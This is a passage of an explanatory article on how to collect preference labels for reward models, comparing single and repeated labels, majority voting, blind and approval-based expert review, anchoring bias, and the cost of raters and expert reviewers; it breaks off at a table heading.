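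Repeated labels help more on some items than on others. Sheng and colleagues gave every item three labels from 60% accurate raters, then compared ways of distributing further labels. Spreading them evenly produced decision trees with an average accuracy of 73.7%. Giving priority to items whose votes left the answer uncertain raised this to 76.4%, and giving priority to items whose labels a set of trained models predicted with low confidence raised it to 78.8%. Combining both criteria gave 79.5%. But choosing the items with the most evenly split votes worked badly, because it spent many labels on a few items whose votes stayed close and never returned to items that the first three raters had all mislabeled in the same way.

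### Judging raters from single labels

The rule of thumb leaves out a drawback of single labels. The Dawid-Skene method estimates raters' accuracy from their agreement with each other, so if every item has only one label, it treats every rater as perfect.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, get around this by comparing raters with a model instead of with each other. Their method has four steps:

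1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Treat the model's predictions as the true answers and estimate each rater's error rates from them.
3. Use these error rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is for every item, given the label it received.
4. Train the model again, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

The method works because once a model has learned the general pattern, its predictions will match a careful rater's labels more often than a careless rater's. Each rater has to label enough items for the difference to show.

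Khetan and colleagues prove that for questions with two answers, one label per item is the best use of a large budget if raters are at least 82.5% accurate. They don't establish that repeated labels are better below that threshold, so the theorem is consistent with the rule of thumb, which favors single labels at any accuracy when items are free. The theorem rests on an upper bound for the model's error, and this bound penalizes noise more heavily than the rule does. With one label per item, the number of labels the bound requires grows as 1/(2p − 1)⁴, where p is rater accuracy. In their experiments, single labels were still best with much less reliable raters.

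One of those experiments used 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and simulated raters, of whom about a fifth were always right and the rest answered at random. The researchers kept the total number of labels fixed, so labeling each photograph twice meant using half as many photographs. Their own method did best with one label per photograph. With the standard Dawid-Skene method, however, going from one label per photograph to five improved the model, because the extra labels made it possible to tell good raters from bad ones.

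Single labels also did better on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with a budget of 1.2 million simulated labels, and on MS-COCO, with a budget of 35,000 labels from real crowdworkers. The models were large neural networks, which can memorize noise at least as easily as a decision tree, so a model's flexibility alone does not determine whether single or repeated labels work better. Dorner and Hardt (2024), reviewing earlier work in *Don't Label Twice*, report that Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) also found that more items with one label each worked better than fewer items with several when they fine-tuned language models on data with realistic errors.

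A team could use a reward model to evaluate preference raters in the same way, but errors that raters share would again distort the results. If most raters favor long answers, the reward model will too, and a rater who correctly prefers a short answer will look unreliable.

### What a majority vote throws away

A majority vote gives a 2–1 split and a unanimous 3–0 vote the same label, so the model cannot learn which pairs were close. This loss is built into the rule of thumb, which scores three votes only by the accuracy of their majority.

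Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculate how much precision is lost by training a model on majority labels instead of on every vote separately. In their basic setting, each item has a score, which determines every rater's chance of giving a certain answer through the same sigmoid curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. When there are many items, the variance of the model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of raters per item with separate votes, but only to the square root of that number with majority labels. Going from one rater to nine cuts the variance to about a ninth with separate votes and to about a third with majority labels.

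In this setting, when votes are kept separate, only their total number matters, so three votes on one item are as useful as one vote on each of three items, provided there are already many items. That would lower the break-even cost of a new item from about the cost of one label to zero, and any cost of producing new pairs would favor repeated labels.

Majority labels also make the model overconfident. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, A's score should be 0.85 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model trains on majorities of three, A wins 78.4% of the votes and the score gap grows to 1.29 points. With majorities of nine, it grows to 2.21. The model still ranks A above B, but it overestimates the share of raters who prefer A.

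The advantage of keeping votes separate depends on modeling the raters correctly. If raters follow different curves, for instance because some are more careful, but the model assumes they are alike, adding raters does little to reduce the variance, while majority labels keep improving at their slower rate. Cheng and colleagues therefore see practical value in combining votes when a team cannot model its raters well. However, in their experiments on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, models that used all the votes were better calibrated and made fewer errors than models trained on majority labels.

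Sheng and colleagues found something similar with their decision trees. They gave the model weighted copies of each item, one for every answer raters had chosen. With raters who were 60% accurate, this always worked at least as well as a majority vote and usually better. With raters who were 80% accurate, it made no difference. It makes sense to store the individual votes whichever method a team plans to use, because the team can't recover them later from the majority label.

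### Labels for test sets

Teams also need labels to test models. Dorner and Hardt show that when the goal is to find the better of two models, labeling more test items is often better than making each label more accurate. They study classifiers that choose between two answers, as a reward model does when it picks the better response in a pair. They prove that, for a sufficiently large budget, one label per test item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. A numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings suggests that the same holds for small budgets.

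Suppose one reward model is right on 77% of pairs and another on 75%, and their errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If the test labels are 70% accurate, the expected gap between the two measured scores shrinks from 2 points to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Using the majority of three labels per pair widens it to 2 × 0.568 = 1.14 points, or 42% more. But with the same budget, the test set has a third as many pairs, which makes the random error in the gap about 73% larger, so the better model is harder to identify than with single labels.

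Dorner and Hardt note that repeated labels may still be worthwhile if producing items is expensive, if the team needs to know a model's exact accuracy and not just which model is better, or if label errors systematically favor the worse model. Their proof also requires raters to be right more than half the time on every item, so it doesn't cover pairs on which most raters prefer the worse response. They suggest first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to improve the instructions and the choice of raters, then labeling each item in a large test set once.

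In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) often recommend more than ten raters per item. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but much of the disagreement comes from what they want to measure. They fitted a simulator to existing datasets and used it to compare a model that answers just as people do with one that deviates somewhat, looking for the smallest number of labels that could reliably distinguish the two. In one comparison, they scored each model by how often its most common answer matched the raters' most common answer. In another, they used total variation, which measures how closely the whole spread of a model's answers matches the raters' spread.

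| Dataset | Matching the most common answer | Matching the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 labels, 1 per item | 250 labels, 40 per item |
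| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

On four of the five datasets, one or two labels per item were best for matching the most common answer, in line with Dorner and Hardt's result. The fifth dataset had 12 possible answers, so its result does not carry over directly to a choice between A and B. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters to measure the range of opinion. One label cannot show whether people are split 55–45 or 95–5 on an item.

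The very large panels in the table cover few items. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per item covers only eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 per item cover a single tweet. A test on so few items might detect a difference between two simulated models, but a team would learn little from it about how a real model behaves on other prompts. The best number of raters per item also depends on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value at the same budgets, the best number for measuring the spread of answers on these five datasets was between one and eight. They could not afford to collect new labels to check their simulations.

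## Which errors expert reviewers remove

When most ordinary raters make the same mistake, it survives a vote, but an expert reviewer can correct it. How many of these mistakes the expert corrects depends partly on the expert's knowledge and partly on how the team sets up the review.

### Three forms of review

Suppose a rater has chosen a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The team can have an expert review that label in one of these ways:

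- **Blind review.** The expert labels the pair afresh without seeing the rater's choice. This can catch a slip, a gap in knowledge or a habit such as favoring long answers, unless the expert has the same gap or habit. If the two labels differ, the team does not learn why.
- **Approval review.** The expert sees the rater's choice and approves or overturns it. This catches obvious slips, such as a click on the wrong button, but the wrong dose may survive if the expert skims the answers and finds the choice plausible.
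- **Written correction.** The expert also explains what is wrong with the label. A colleague can then check the explanation, and the team can rewrite its instructions if many raters have misunderstood the same rule. The extra work gives a busy reviewer a reason to approve.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which errors reviewers catch when they can see a label. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables in company reports. Reviewers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the figures that broke a rule about valid values, although the rules were on the screen. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no meaningful difference, so these reviewers were probably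 limited more by their understanding than by their effort.

Some of the reviewers had to supply the right value when they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other reviewers, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same. Requiring corrections may therefore make reviewers more cautious without making the labels more accurate.

### The gain from a review

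Since a reviewer can fix wrong labels but also spoil correct ones, the accuracy after review is:

accuracy = p + f × [(1 − p) × d − p × w]

Here p is the accuracy before review and f is the share of items reviewed. The reviewer catches a share d of the wrong labels and overturns a share w of the correct ones.

In the running example, an ordinary rater is right 70% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and a review costs as much as four labels. One label on every pair plus a review of half the pairs therefore costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 labels per pair, the same as a majority vote of three. If the expert works blind and errs independently of the rater, d is 0.9 and w is 0.1:

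0.7 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.80

The formula also applies to majority voting. Two more raters correct a wrong first label if both are right (a probability of 0.7² = 0.49) and overturn a correct one if both are wrong (0.3² = 0.09). The table adds a hypothetical expert who sees the first label and is reluctant to change it.

| Bought after the first label | Pairs covered | Errors caught | Correct labels overturned | Final accuracy |
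|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind expert review | 50% | 90% | 10% | 80.0% |
| Two more ordinary labels | 100% | 49% | 9% | 78.4% |
| Approval by a swayed expert | 50% | 60% | 3% | 78.0% |

The swayed expert changes fewer correct labels to wrong ones but misses more errors. Per 100 reviews, the blind expert adds a net 20 correct labels and the swayed expert about 16. Approval review would therefore have to cost about a fifth less than blind review to add as many correct labels for the same money.

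When a blind expert's label replaces the rater's, the formula shortens to p + f × (e − p), where e is the expert's accuracy. It doesn't matter whether the expert and the rater tend to make the same mistakes, because e already accounts for the expert's mistakes. Voting, however, becomes less accurate when raters share mistakes. In the earlier example with shared errors, the accuracy of a majority of three falls to 76%, while blind review of half the pairs still gives 80% if the expert is right 90% of the time on average.

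The expert does have to be very good. At this price, blind review beats a majority of three only if the expert is at least 87% accurate, or 82% in the shared-error example. Review can even do harm. If the existing labels are 95% accurate, replacing them with those of a 90% accurate expert makes them worse. (All of this assumes that the team picks pairs for review at random, which is rarely the best way to use an expert.)

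Two kinds of error can also matter unequally, as they do in cancer screening. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, adding a blind second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, but 530 more women were called back without a cancer being found. A screening program may accept those extra callbacks in order to find more cancers. With preference labels, overturning a correct label and missing a wrong one count equally as errors.

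### Whether an earlier label sways the reviewer

The swayed expert in the table is invented, but experiments have found the effect among highly trained people. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a randomized trial, 149 specialists in skin pathology each diagnosed 18 biopsies. At least a year later they diagnosed the same biopsies again, but for some biopsies they also saw another specialist's diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own first one. Compared with seeing no other diagnosis, seeing a more severe one made them 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own, and seeing a less severe one made them 1.38 times as likely to lower it.

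The trend was similar among participants who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so a team can't solve the problem by asking reviewers whether they are impartial. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, even specialists who had been right the first time were 1.96 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis if they saw one.

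Seeing earlier diagnoses does not always make reviewers less accurate. *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared panels of three skin pathologists on 100 difficult biopsies. A single specialist matched the reference diagnosis 65.3% of the time. Panels matched it 69.2% of the time when everyone worked blind and 69.9% when the second and third members saw the earlier diagnoses, which is practically the same.

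The two findings are compatible. The trial showed people only diagnoses that contradicted their own, whereas Kerr and colleagues passed on whatever the earlier specialists had concluded, which was often right. The panel members were also about equally skilled, so they lost little accuracy by deferring to a colleague. An expert who defers to an ordinary rater can lose more accuracy. In the running example, the rater's label is wrong 30% of the time and the expert's own judgment is wrong 10% of the time.

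Even in Kerr and colleagues' study, seeing earlier diagnoses made agreement less informative. When the final diagnosis was wrong, all three panel members had agreed in 29.9% of cases if they could see earlier diagnoses and in 19.0% if they could not. Third reviewers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier reviewers. A team that treats agreement between rater and expert as a sign of a reliable label should therefore hide the rater's label from the expert.

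The effect may be smaller in routine work. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied the records of 1.1 million women whose mammograms two readers had checked. In first-time screenings, when the first reader wanted a woman to come back for tests, the second agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no problem, hiding the decision made almost no difference. The screening centers were not randomly assigned to blind or open reading, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

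Labels from software can sway reviewers as well. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had five trained students annotate the grammar of 360 sentences. Some started from scratch, while others corrected the output of one of two programs and had to actively mark what they approved. Each program seemed to make 31% to 49% fewer errors when measured against corrected versions of its own output than against labels a person had started from scratch. Judges who did not know where the labels came from preferred the human-based ones in 57% to 64% of disagreements, so the reviewers had left real errors in the programs' output.

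Voting does not remove this influence if everyone sees the same suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers, in groups of five, tagged quotations with themes. The majority chose 40% of an AI's suggested tags when workers could not see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. Full agreement was also more common with visible suggestions. The task was subjective, so many suggestions may have been reasonable, but the five votes were no longer independent.

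The suggestions didn't save time in that experiment either, although the workers also had to rate them, which may have slowed the work. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found a clearer saving in image labeling. It reports that annotators take significantly longer without a proposed category, but accept one too readily when it is given. A team therefore has to measure on its own task whether approval review saves enough time to make up for the errors it misses.

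In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators who saw high-quality label suggestions were more accurate and consistent than those who saw none, and they kept rejecting more than a quarter of the suggestions. Showing reviewers an existing label is riskiest when those labels are often wrong, which is also when a team most needs a reviewer.

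Existing labels also sway AI reviewers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that AI judges corrected 21.6% of wrong labels when they couldn't see the earlier label, but only 11.3% when they saw it along with other information about the case. In a separate test, showing the judges a wrong label changed about 10% of their correct judgments to match it.

As a compromise, Kerr and colleagues suggest that reviewers work blind first and then discuss any disagreement. Some newer projects use a similar process. For *AFVE-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI models revise text, the reviewer recorded a judgment with the raters' labels hidden, then saw the labels in random order, without names, and recorded a final decision with evidence and a reason. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), on matching patients to clinical trials, reviewers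 whose blind verdict differed from the reference saw the reasoning behind the reference. They could keep their own verdict, so that the team could tell errors in the reference from legitimate disagreement.

Hiding annotators' names from reviewers also matters. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who check one annotator's work at a time soon form an opinion of that person, and may then overlook errors or judge acceptable work too harshly.

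### Where expertise matters most

Experts have the largest advantage on questions that other people cannot answer even with time and a search engine. GPQA, published in 2023, has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the subject answered 65% correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognized as flawed. Guessing would give 25%, and highly skilled people from other fields got 34% after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access.

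A preference rater chooses between two answers, whereas GPQA offers four. If people either know the answer or guess, the GPQA figures correspond to about 56% accuracy for non-experts and 77% for experts on pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Matching one such expert would take a majority vote of nearly 40 non-experts, even if their errors were independent. Their errors probably would not be independent, because GPQA's hardest subset contains 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. A majority vote among those non-experts would have been wrong on every one.

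*GPQA* uses deliberately difficult questions, so the gap will be much smaller on everyday prompts. It is also weak evidence of how experts perform outside their own field. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, recruited separate experts for each of 30 college subjects. A senior annotator who knows the labeling rules well may be no better than an ordinary rater on a chemistry problem.

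Specialization can matter even within a profession. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* examined 240 skin biopsies and found the fewest misclassifications when all the reviewers had specialist training in skin pathology, and the most when all were general pathologists. But some early melanomas remained hard to classify under every strategy, even when all the reviewers were specialists.

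Reviewers who know the subject can also miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers check chatbot answers to medical questions section by section. Medical experts or professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the first checkers had disagreed with each other or with an AI model. Measured against the resulting labels, an individual first checker had found only about 20% of the sections with errors. The rate was low in all three groups, including the medical professionals.

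The medical experts in the second round judged each section on their own before reading any comments, and 35% of these initial judgments already reported a major error, so looking closely at a suspicious passage evidently helps reviewers find errors. The 20% may still be too low, because some reviewers counted problems the first checkers had not been told to look for, such as missing information. A persuasive comment could also have convinced a reviewer of an error that was not there.

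Many of these errors did not show up in overall ratings. Most answers that had at least three sections and received the highest possible average rating for accuracy had an error in at least one section. An expert who only picks the better of two long answers might overlook similar errors, so it makes sense to have the expert check the main claims before choosing.

### When specialists discuss their disagreements

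A vote among experts can still miss what they would find together. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded nearly 2,000 photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists, who are eye doctors without that further specialization, graded the same photographs. With the consensus as the reference label, they detected these shares of the moderate or worse cases:

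| Graders | Each grader alone | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% | 88.1% |

This comparison favors the specialists because they set the reference themselves. Even so, their majority vote missed 11.9% of the cases, and two of the three did no better alone than the ophthalmologists. Voting improved on the best specialist's result by 6 percentage points, and discussion then added about twice as much.

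The discussions mostly corrected cases where the majority had overlooked disease. The specialists' majority had found no disease in 80 photographs that the consensus later graded as mild or moderate, while the reverse happened nine times. The ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. In 36% of these, the main reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20%, it was a dispute over whether a mark was a flaw in the image, such as dust on the lens. In a discussion, a grader who spots such a detail can point it out to the others instead of being outvoted. The specialists also used the discussions to agree on more precise boundaries between grades.

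Discussing all of the more than 1.6 million training images would have been far too expensive, so Krause and colleagues obtained consensus grades for 3,737 images, or 0.22% of the development data. They used these grades to choose the model's settings, such as image resolution, and trained the model itself on the cheaper grades. Its AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease was 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier version. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one.

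Krause and colleagues credit the small consensus set with a substantial improvement, but their comparison cannot show how much of it came from the expert grades, because the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a different architecture. Sharper images alone raised the score to 0.960. The benefit to measurement is better supported. Scores varied less when the team used consensus grades, which made it easier to tell whether a change had helped. A preference-labeling team could likewise reserve its most careful reviews for a small set used to compare reward models. The experiment did not test whether consensus grades would also have been worth buying for training.

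### Experts as the standard

The calculations so far use an expert accuracy of 90%, but experts often disagree with each other. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI models, includes physicians' judgments of whether responses meet specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which were judged by two physicians.

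If physicians are equally accurate and err independently, agreement of 55% implies that each is right 66% of the time, and agreement of 75% implies 85%. The overall split rate implies about 87%, the accuracy at which blind review matches a majority vote of three in the running example. These estimates are rough because the physicians were checking criteria instead of choosing between two responses, and some disagreements may have had no right answer.

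Replacing a few unusual physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, while the criterion being judged explained 15.8%. Almost all the rest depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

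Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that reviewers disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving reviewers more information might therefore prevent some disagreements, and it may cost less than hiring another expert. But the gain would probably be small, since these information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

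An expert who knows the subject can also misjudge what users want. A doctor may prefer an answer that covers every exception, while a patient prefers one short enough to follow. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, because measuring it requires experts and a model's actual users to judge the same pairs. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that training data for a reward model should reflect the preferences of its intended audience. But it also argues that existing models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them further.

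A preference label mixes questions of fact with questions of taste. An expert is better at judging whether a dose is correct, but a sample of users is better at judging which explanation they find clearer. If the reference label is what users prefer, and an expert matches it 70% of the time, the same as an ordinary rater, blind review costs four times as much as another label and adds nothing to accuracy. A team can limit this problem by letting experts overturn a label only for stated reasons, such as a factual error or a broken rule, and leaving the choice of style to people who resemble the model's users.

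## What labels and reviews cost

In the running example, an expert review costs as much as four ordinary labels. In real projects, it could plausibly cost anywhere from half a label to more than 30, depending on who reviews and how long it takes. Vendors rarely publish a separate price for review, so a team usually has to estimate the cost from hourly pay and its own timings.

### The parts of the bill

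Measured in ordinary labels, a finished preference pair costs:

cost = c + n + f × R + h

Here c is the cost of producing a pair, n the number of ordinary labels per pair, f the share of pairs that an expert reviews, R the price of an expert review relative to an ordinary label, and h each pair's share of overhead, such as recruiting, training, supervision and rework. Suppose a label costs $0.50, producing a pair costs the same, each pair gets one label, an expert reviews a quarter of the pairs at $2 each, and overhead is $0.25 per pair. Each pair then costs 1 + 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 = 3.5 times the price of a label, or $1.75.

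Item cost depends mostly on where the prompts come from. Prompts from existing chat logs are almost free, but if someone spends three minutes writing a prompt and a rater on the same wage needs one minute to label the pair, the item costs at least as much as three labels. Platform fees can also raise the item cost. In a worked example in AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, a company has three people review each of 200,000 document pages. It pays each reviewer $0.012 per page and pays Amazon $0.02 to $0.03 per page, however many people review it, for a total of $12,200. With one reviewer per page, the total would be $7,400, so tripling the reviews adds only 65% to the bill.

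Overhead adds more to the cost of each item when experts do the work, because each expert usually handles fewer items. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a research project on learning from preferences, paid crowdworkers $0.50 to read its guidelines, the price of two labels. But onboarding and initial assessments can take two to three hours, according to *AI Trainer Salary*, a pay guide from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI labs. If a team pays for three hours of training, that adds $0.06 per pair for a rater who earns $20 an hour and labels 1,000 pairs, and $3 per pair for an expert who earns $100 an hour and reviews only 100.

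Supervision can also be expensive. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a preference dataset for models that handle images and video, employed more than 50 annotators and eight experts to support them. If everyone worked the same hours and experts cost three times as much per hour, the experts would add nearly half to the annotators' wage bill. The project also re-annotated low-quality samples. A team that rejects a tenth of its labels and pays for replacements spends about 11% more per usable label.

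### What raters and experts earn

Most public figures are hourly rates that platforms advertise to workers. The staffing company HireArt collected more than 150 data points for *What We Learned from Our AI Compensation Survey* (2025), and Mercor estimated its ranges from job listings. DataAnnotation states its own rates in *Does Data Annotation Pay Well*, Braintrust in *AI Training Jobs / Gig Work*, and the AI company Cohere in two job postings, *Data Annotation Specialist, Generalist* and *Data Annotation Specialist, Data Science*.

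| Hourly pay | General work | Coding | Specialist subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireArt, February 2025 | $20–25 | $50–65 | |
| Mercor, early 2026 | $12–25 | $25–53 | $75–200+ |
| DataAnnotation, undated | $20–30+ | up to $60 | $50–100+ |
| Braintrust, undated | $25–60 | | $60–150 |
| Cohere, undated | 30 Canadian dollars | 40 Canadian dollars | |

Ratios are more reliable within a row than between rows, because platforms pay very different rates for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks median advertised rates on public job boards. For roles open to US residents in the four weeks to December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the medians ran from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Comparing generalists on a low-paying platform with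 doctors on a high-paying one would therefore greatly overestimate the cost of expertise.

The high rates that make headlines are unusual. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes an offer to civil rights attorneys. A posting on the North Carolina Bar Association's career site lists pay of about $90 an hour for lawyers to do work closer to ordinary preference labeling, including comparing models side by side. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that about 30% of AI trainers on the hiring platform Deel made $15 to $20 an hour, 19% made $50 to $75, and only 6% made $100 or more.

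These figures compare subjects, but a reviewer of everyday chat is usually a senior annotator with no special subject. Public pay data for that role are scarce. The Interview Guys' *10 Best AI Data Labeling and Annotation Jobs in 2026*, a career blog post, cites Glassdoor estimates that trainers on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for annotators, earn about $61,000 a year and reviewers more than $136,000, a ratio of 2.2. This is weak evidence because someone with the title "AI reviewer" may not check other people's labels.

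### What clients pay

A team that hires through a vendor pays more than the worker earns. In *Mercor*, the newsletter writer selinasstack estimates that Mercor keeps about 35% of what clients pay. Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles* puts contractors' share in similar businesses at 60% to 70%. At 60% to 70%, an hour that earns the worker $50 costs the client $71 to $83.

The markup doesn't change the price ratio between levels of review if the vendor adds the same percentage at every level. If it adds the same dollar amount, expert review becomes relatively cheaper. For example, adding $20 an hour to wages of $20 and $60 lowers the ratio from 3 to 2. Clients seldom know which kind of markup applies, because vendors usually don't publish a price for each level. Digital Divide Data, an annotation vendor, says that charges usually bundle annotation with quality assurance, software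 and project management. A client who buys such a bundle pays for some review without seeing its price.

The public price lists on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's cloud marketplace, illustrate the problem. *Data Labeling Services by Objectways* has a single rate of $6 an hour. iMerit charges $6.12 an hour in *Data Labeling Services by iMerit* and $6.48 in *Human Review Services by iMerit*. The review rate is about 6% higher, but these are separate products, and nothing indicates that more senior people do the review work. Location makes a much larger difference. Pripton charges $25 an hour for US workers in *Data Annotation & Labeling Services By Pripton*, while BasicAI, another vendor, found a Pripton listing at $5.

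Amazon Mechanical Turk was an exception because it published a surcharge for better workers. According to its *Pricing* page, clients paid a fee of 20% on top of the worker's reward, plus another 5% for workers with the "Masters" qualification. Ordering ten or more labels per item raised the basic fee to 40% on all of them, so the tenth label added nearly three times as much to the bill as each of the first nine. The marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). Amazon's labeling service SageMaker Ground Truth still runs, but it closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*.

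### Why minutes matter as much as wages

To convert an hourly rate into a cost per item, a team needs to know how many items a person finishes in an hour. In an image labeling example from BasicAI, an annotator who earns $6 an hour and draws 300 acceptable boxes in that time costs $0.02 per box, while one who draws 60 costs $0.10.

Some preference datasets have published annotation costs. *AlpacaFarm* paid $0.25 per pair in 2023, based on a wage of $15 an hour and about a minute per comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single responses. That averages $0.17 per judgment, or about 33 seconds of work if wages made up the whole cost. Each item was judged four times, so comparing one pair cost about $0.67 in total if comparisons and ratings were equally expensive. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotating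 a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

Labels for long professional tasks cost far more. The experts in GDPval spent more than an hour on the average comparison. At the $90 an hour offered to lawyers, a label would cost at least $90, or 360 times as much as an AlpacaFarm label, because the wage is six times as high and the work takes 60 times as long.

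A fixed price per item can hide how long each item takes. *Data Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* examined 3.8 million tasks from 2014 to 2017 and found a median wage of $1.77 an hour. If an item takes longer than the client expected, a worker on a fixed price earns less per hour and has a reason to hurry through the next one.

The price ratio therefore has two parts:

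R = (expert's hourly cost / rater's hourly cost) × (minutes per review / minutes per label)

An expert who sees the existing label and finds nothing wrong may approve it in less time than it took to make. Blind review should take at least roughly as long as labeling, and longer if the expert runs the code or looks up the dose of a medicine. No published timings seem to compare the two kinds of review for preference pairs, but a team can easily time a few dozen of its own. If reviews that show the label are only slightly faster than blind ones, they are probably a poor use of the budget, since the swayed expert in the earlier example had to be about a fifth cheaper to be worth using.

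### Price ratios by domain

The first column of the table below gives the range of pay ratios, and the other columns multiply it by three hypothetical review times. The range runs from equal pay to 2.2 (Outlier) for general chat, and from 1.3 (Cohere) to 2.6 (HireArt) for coding. For specialist subjects, the lower end is 2.4 (Braintrust). The upper end comes from Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing*, which reports that in 2025 entry-level US generalists earned $12.50 to $15.50 an hour and top medical experts earned from $60 to more than $180.

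| Domain | Hourly pay ratio | Price ratio if a review takes half as long as a label | Equally long | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 1–2.2 | 0.5–1.1 | 1–2.2 | 3–7 |
| Coding | 1.3–2.6 | 0.7–1.3 | 1.3–2.6 | 4–8 |
| Specialist subjects | 2.4–12 | 1.2–6 | 2.4–12 | 7–36 |

These ratios are inferred from pay, so they apply to client prices only if vendors add the same percentage at every level. They are also based on generalist raters, which is often unrealistic for code. If junior developers label at $25 to $53 an hour and software engineers review at the $70 to $110 that Mercor has advertised, the pay ratio is between 2.1 and 2.8. On a legal question that only lawyers can judge, the rater and the reviewer may both be lawyers on $90 an hour, in which case review costs more than another label only if it takes longer.

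### The highest price worth paying

How much a team should pay for an expert depends on what the same money would buy from ordinary raters. By the (2p − 1)² rule of thumb, a pair labeled by a 90% accurate expert is worth 0.64 perfectly labeled pairs, and a pair labeled by a 70% accurate rater is worth 0.16. The first costs c + R to produce and label, and the second costs c + 1. The expert gives at least as much value for money if:

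0.64 / (c + R) ≥ 0.16 / (c + 1), which means R ≤ 4 + 3c

If items are free, an expert label is worth up to four ordinary labels. If producing an item costs as much as labeling it, an expert label is worth up to seven, because a bad label also wastes the money spent on the item.

The limit of seven assumes that the alternative is one ordinary label per pair. With an item cost of one label, though, ordinary raters do better if each pair gets two labels and a third after a split. Compared with that, the expert is worth up to 5.8 labels. The limits change quickly with the expert's accuracy:

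| Expert accuracy | Items free | Item cost of one label, compared with single labels | Item cost of one label, compared with two or three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
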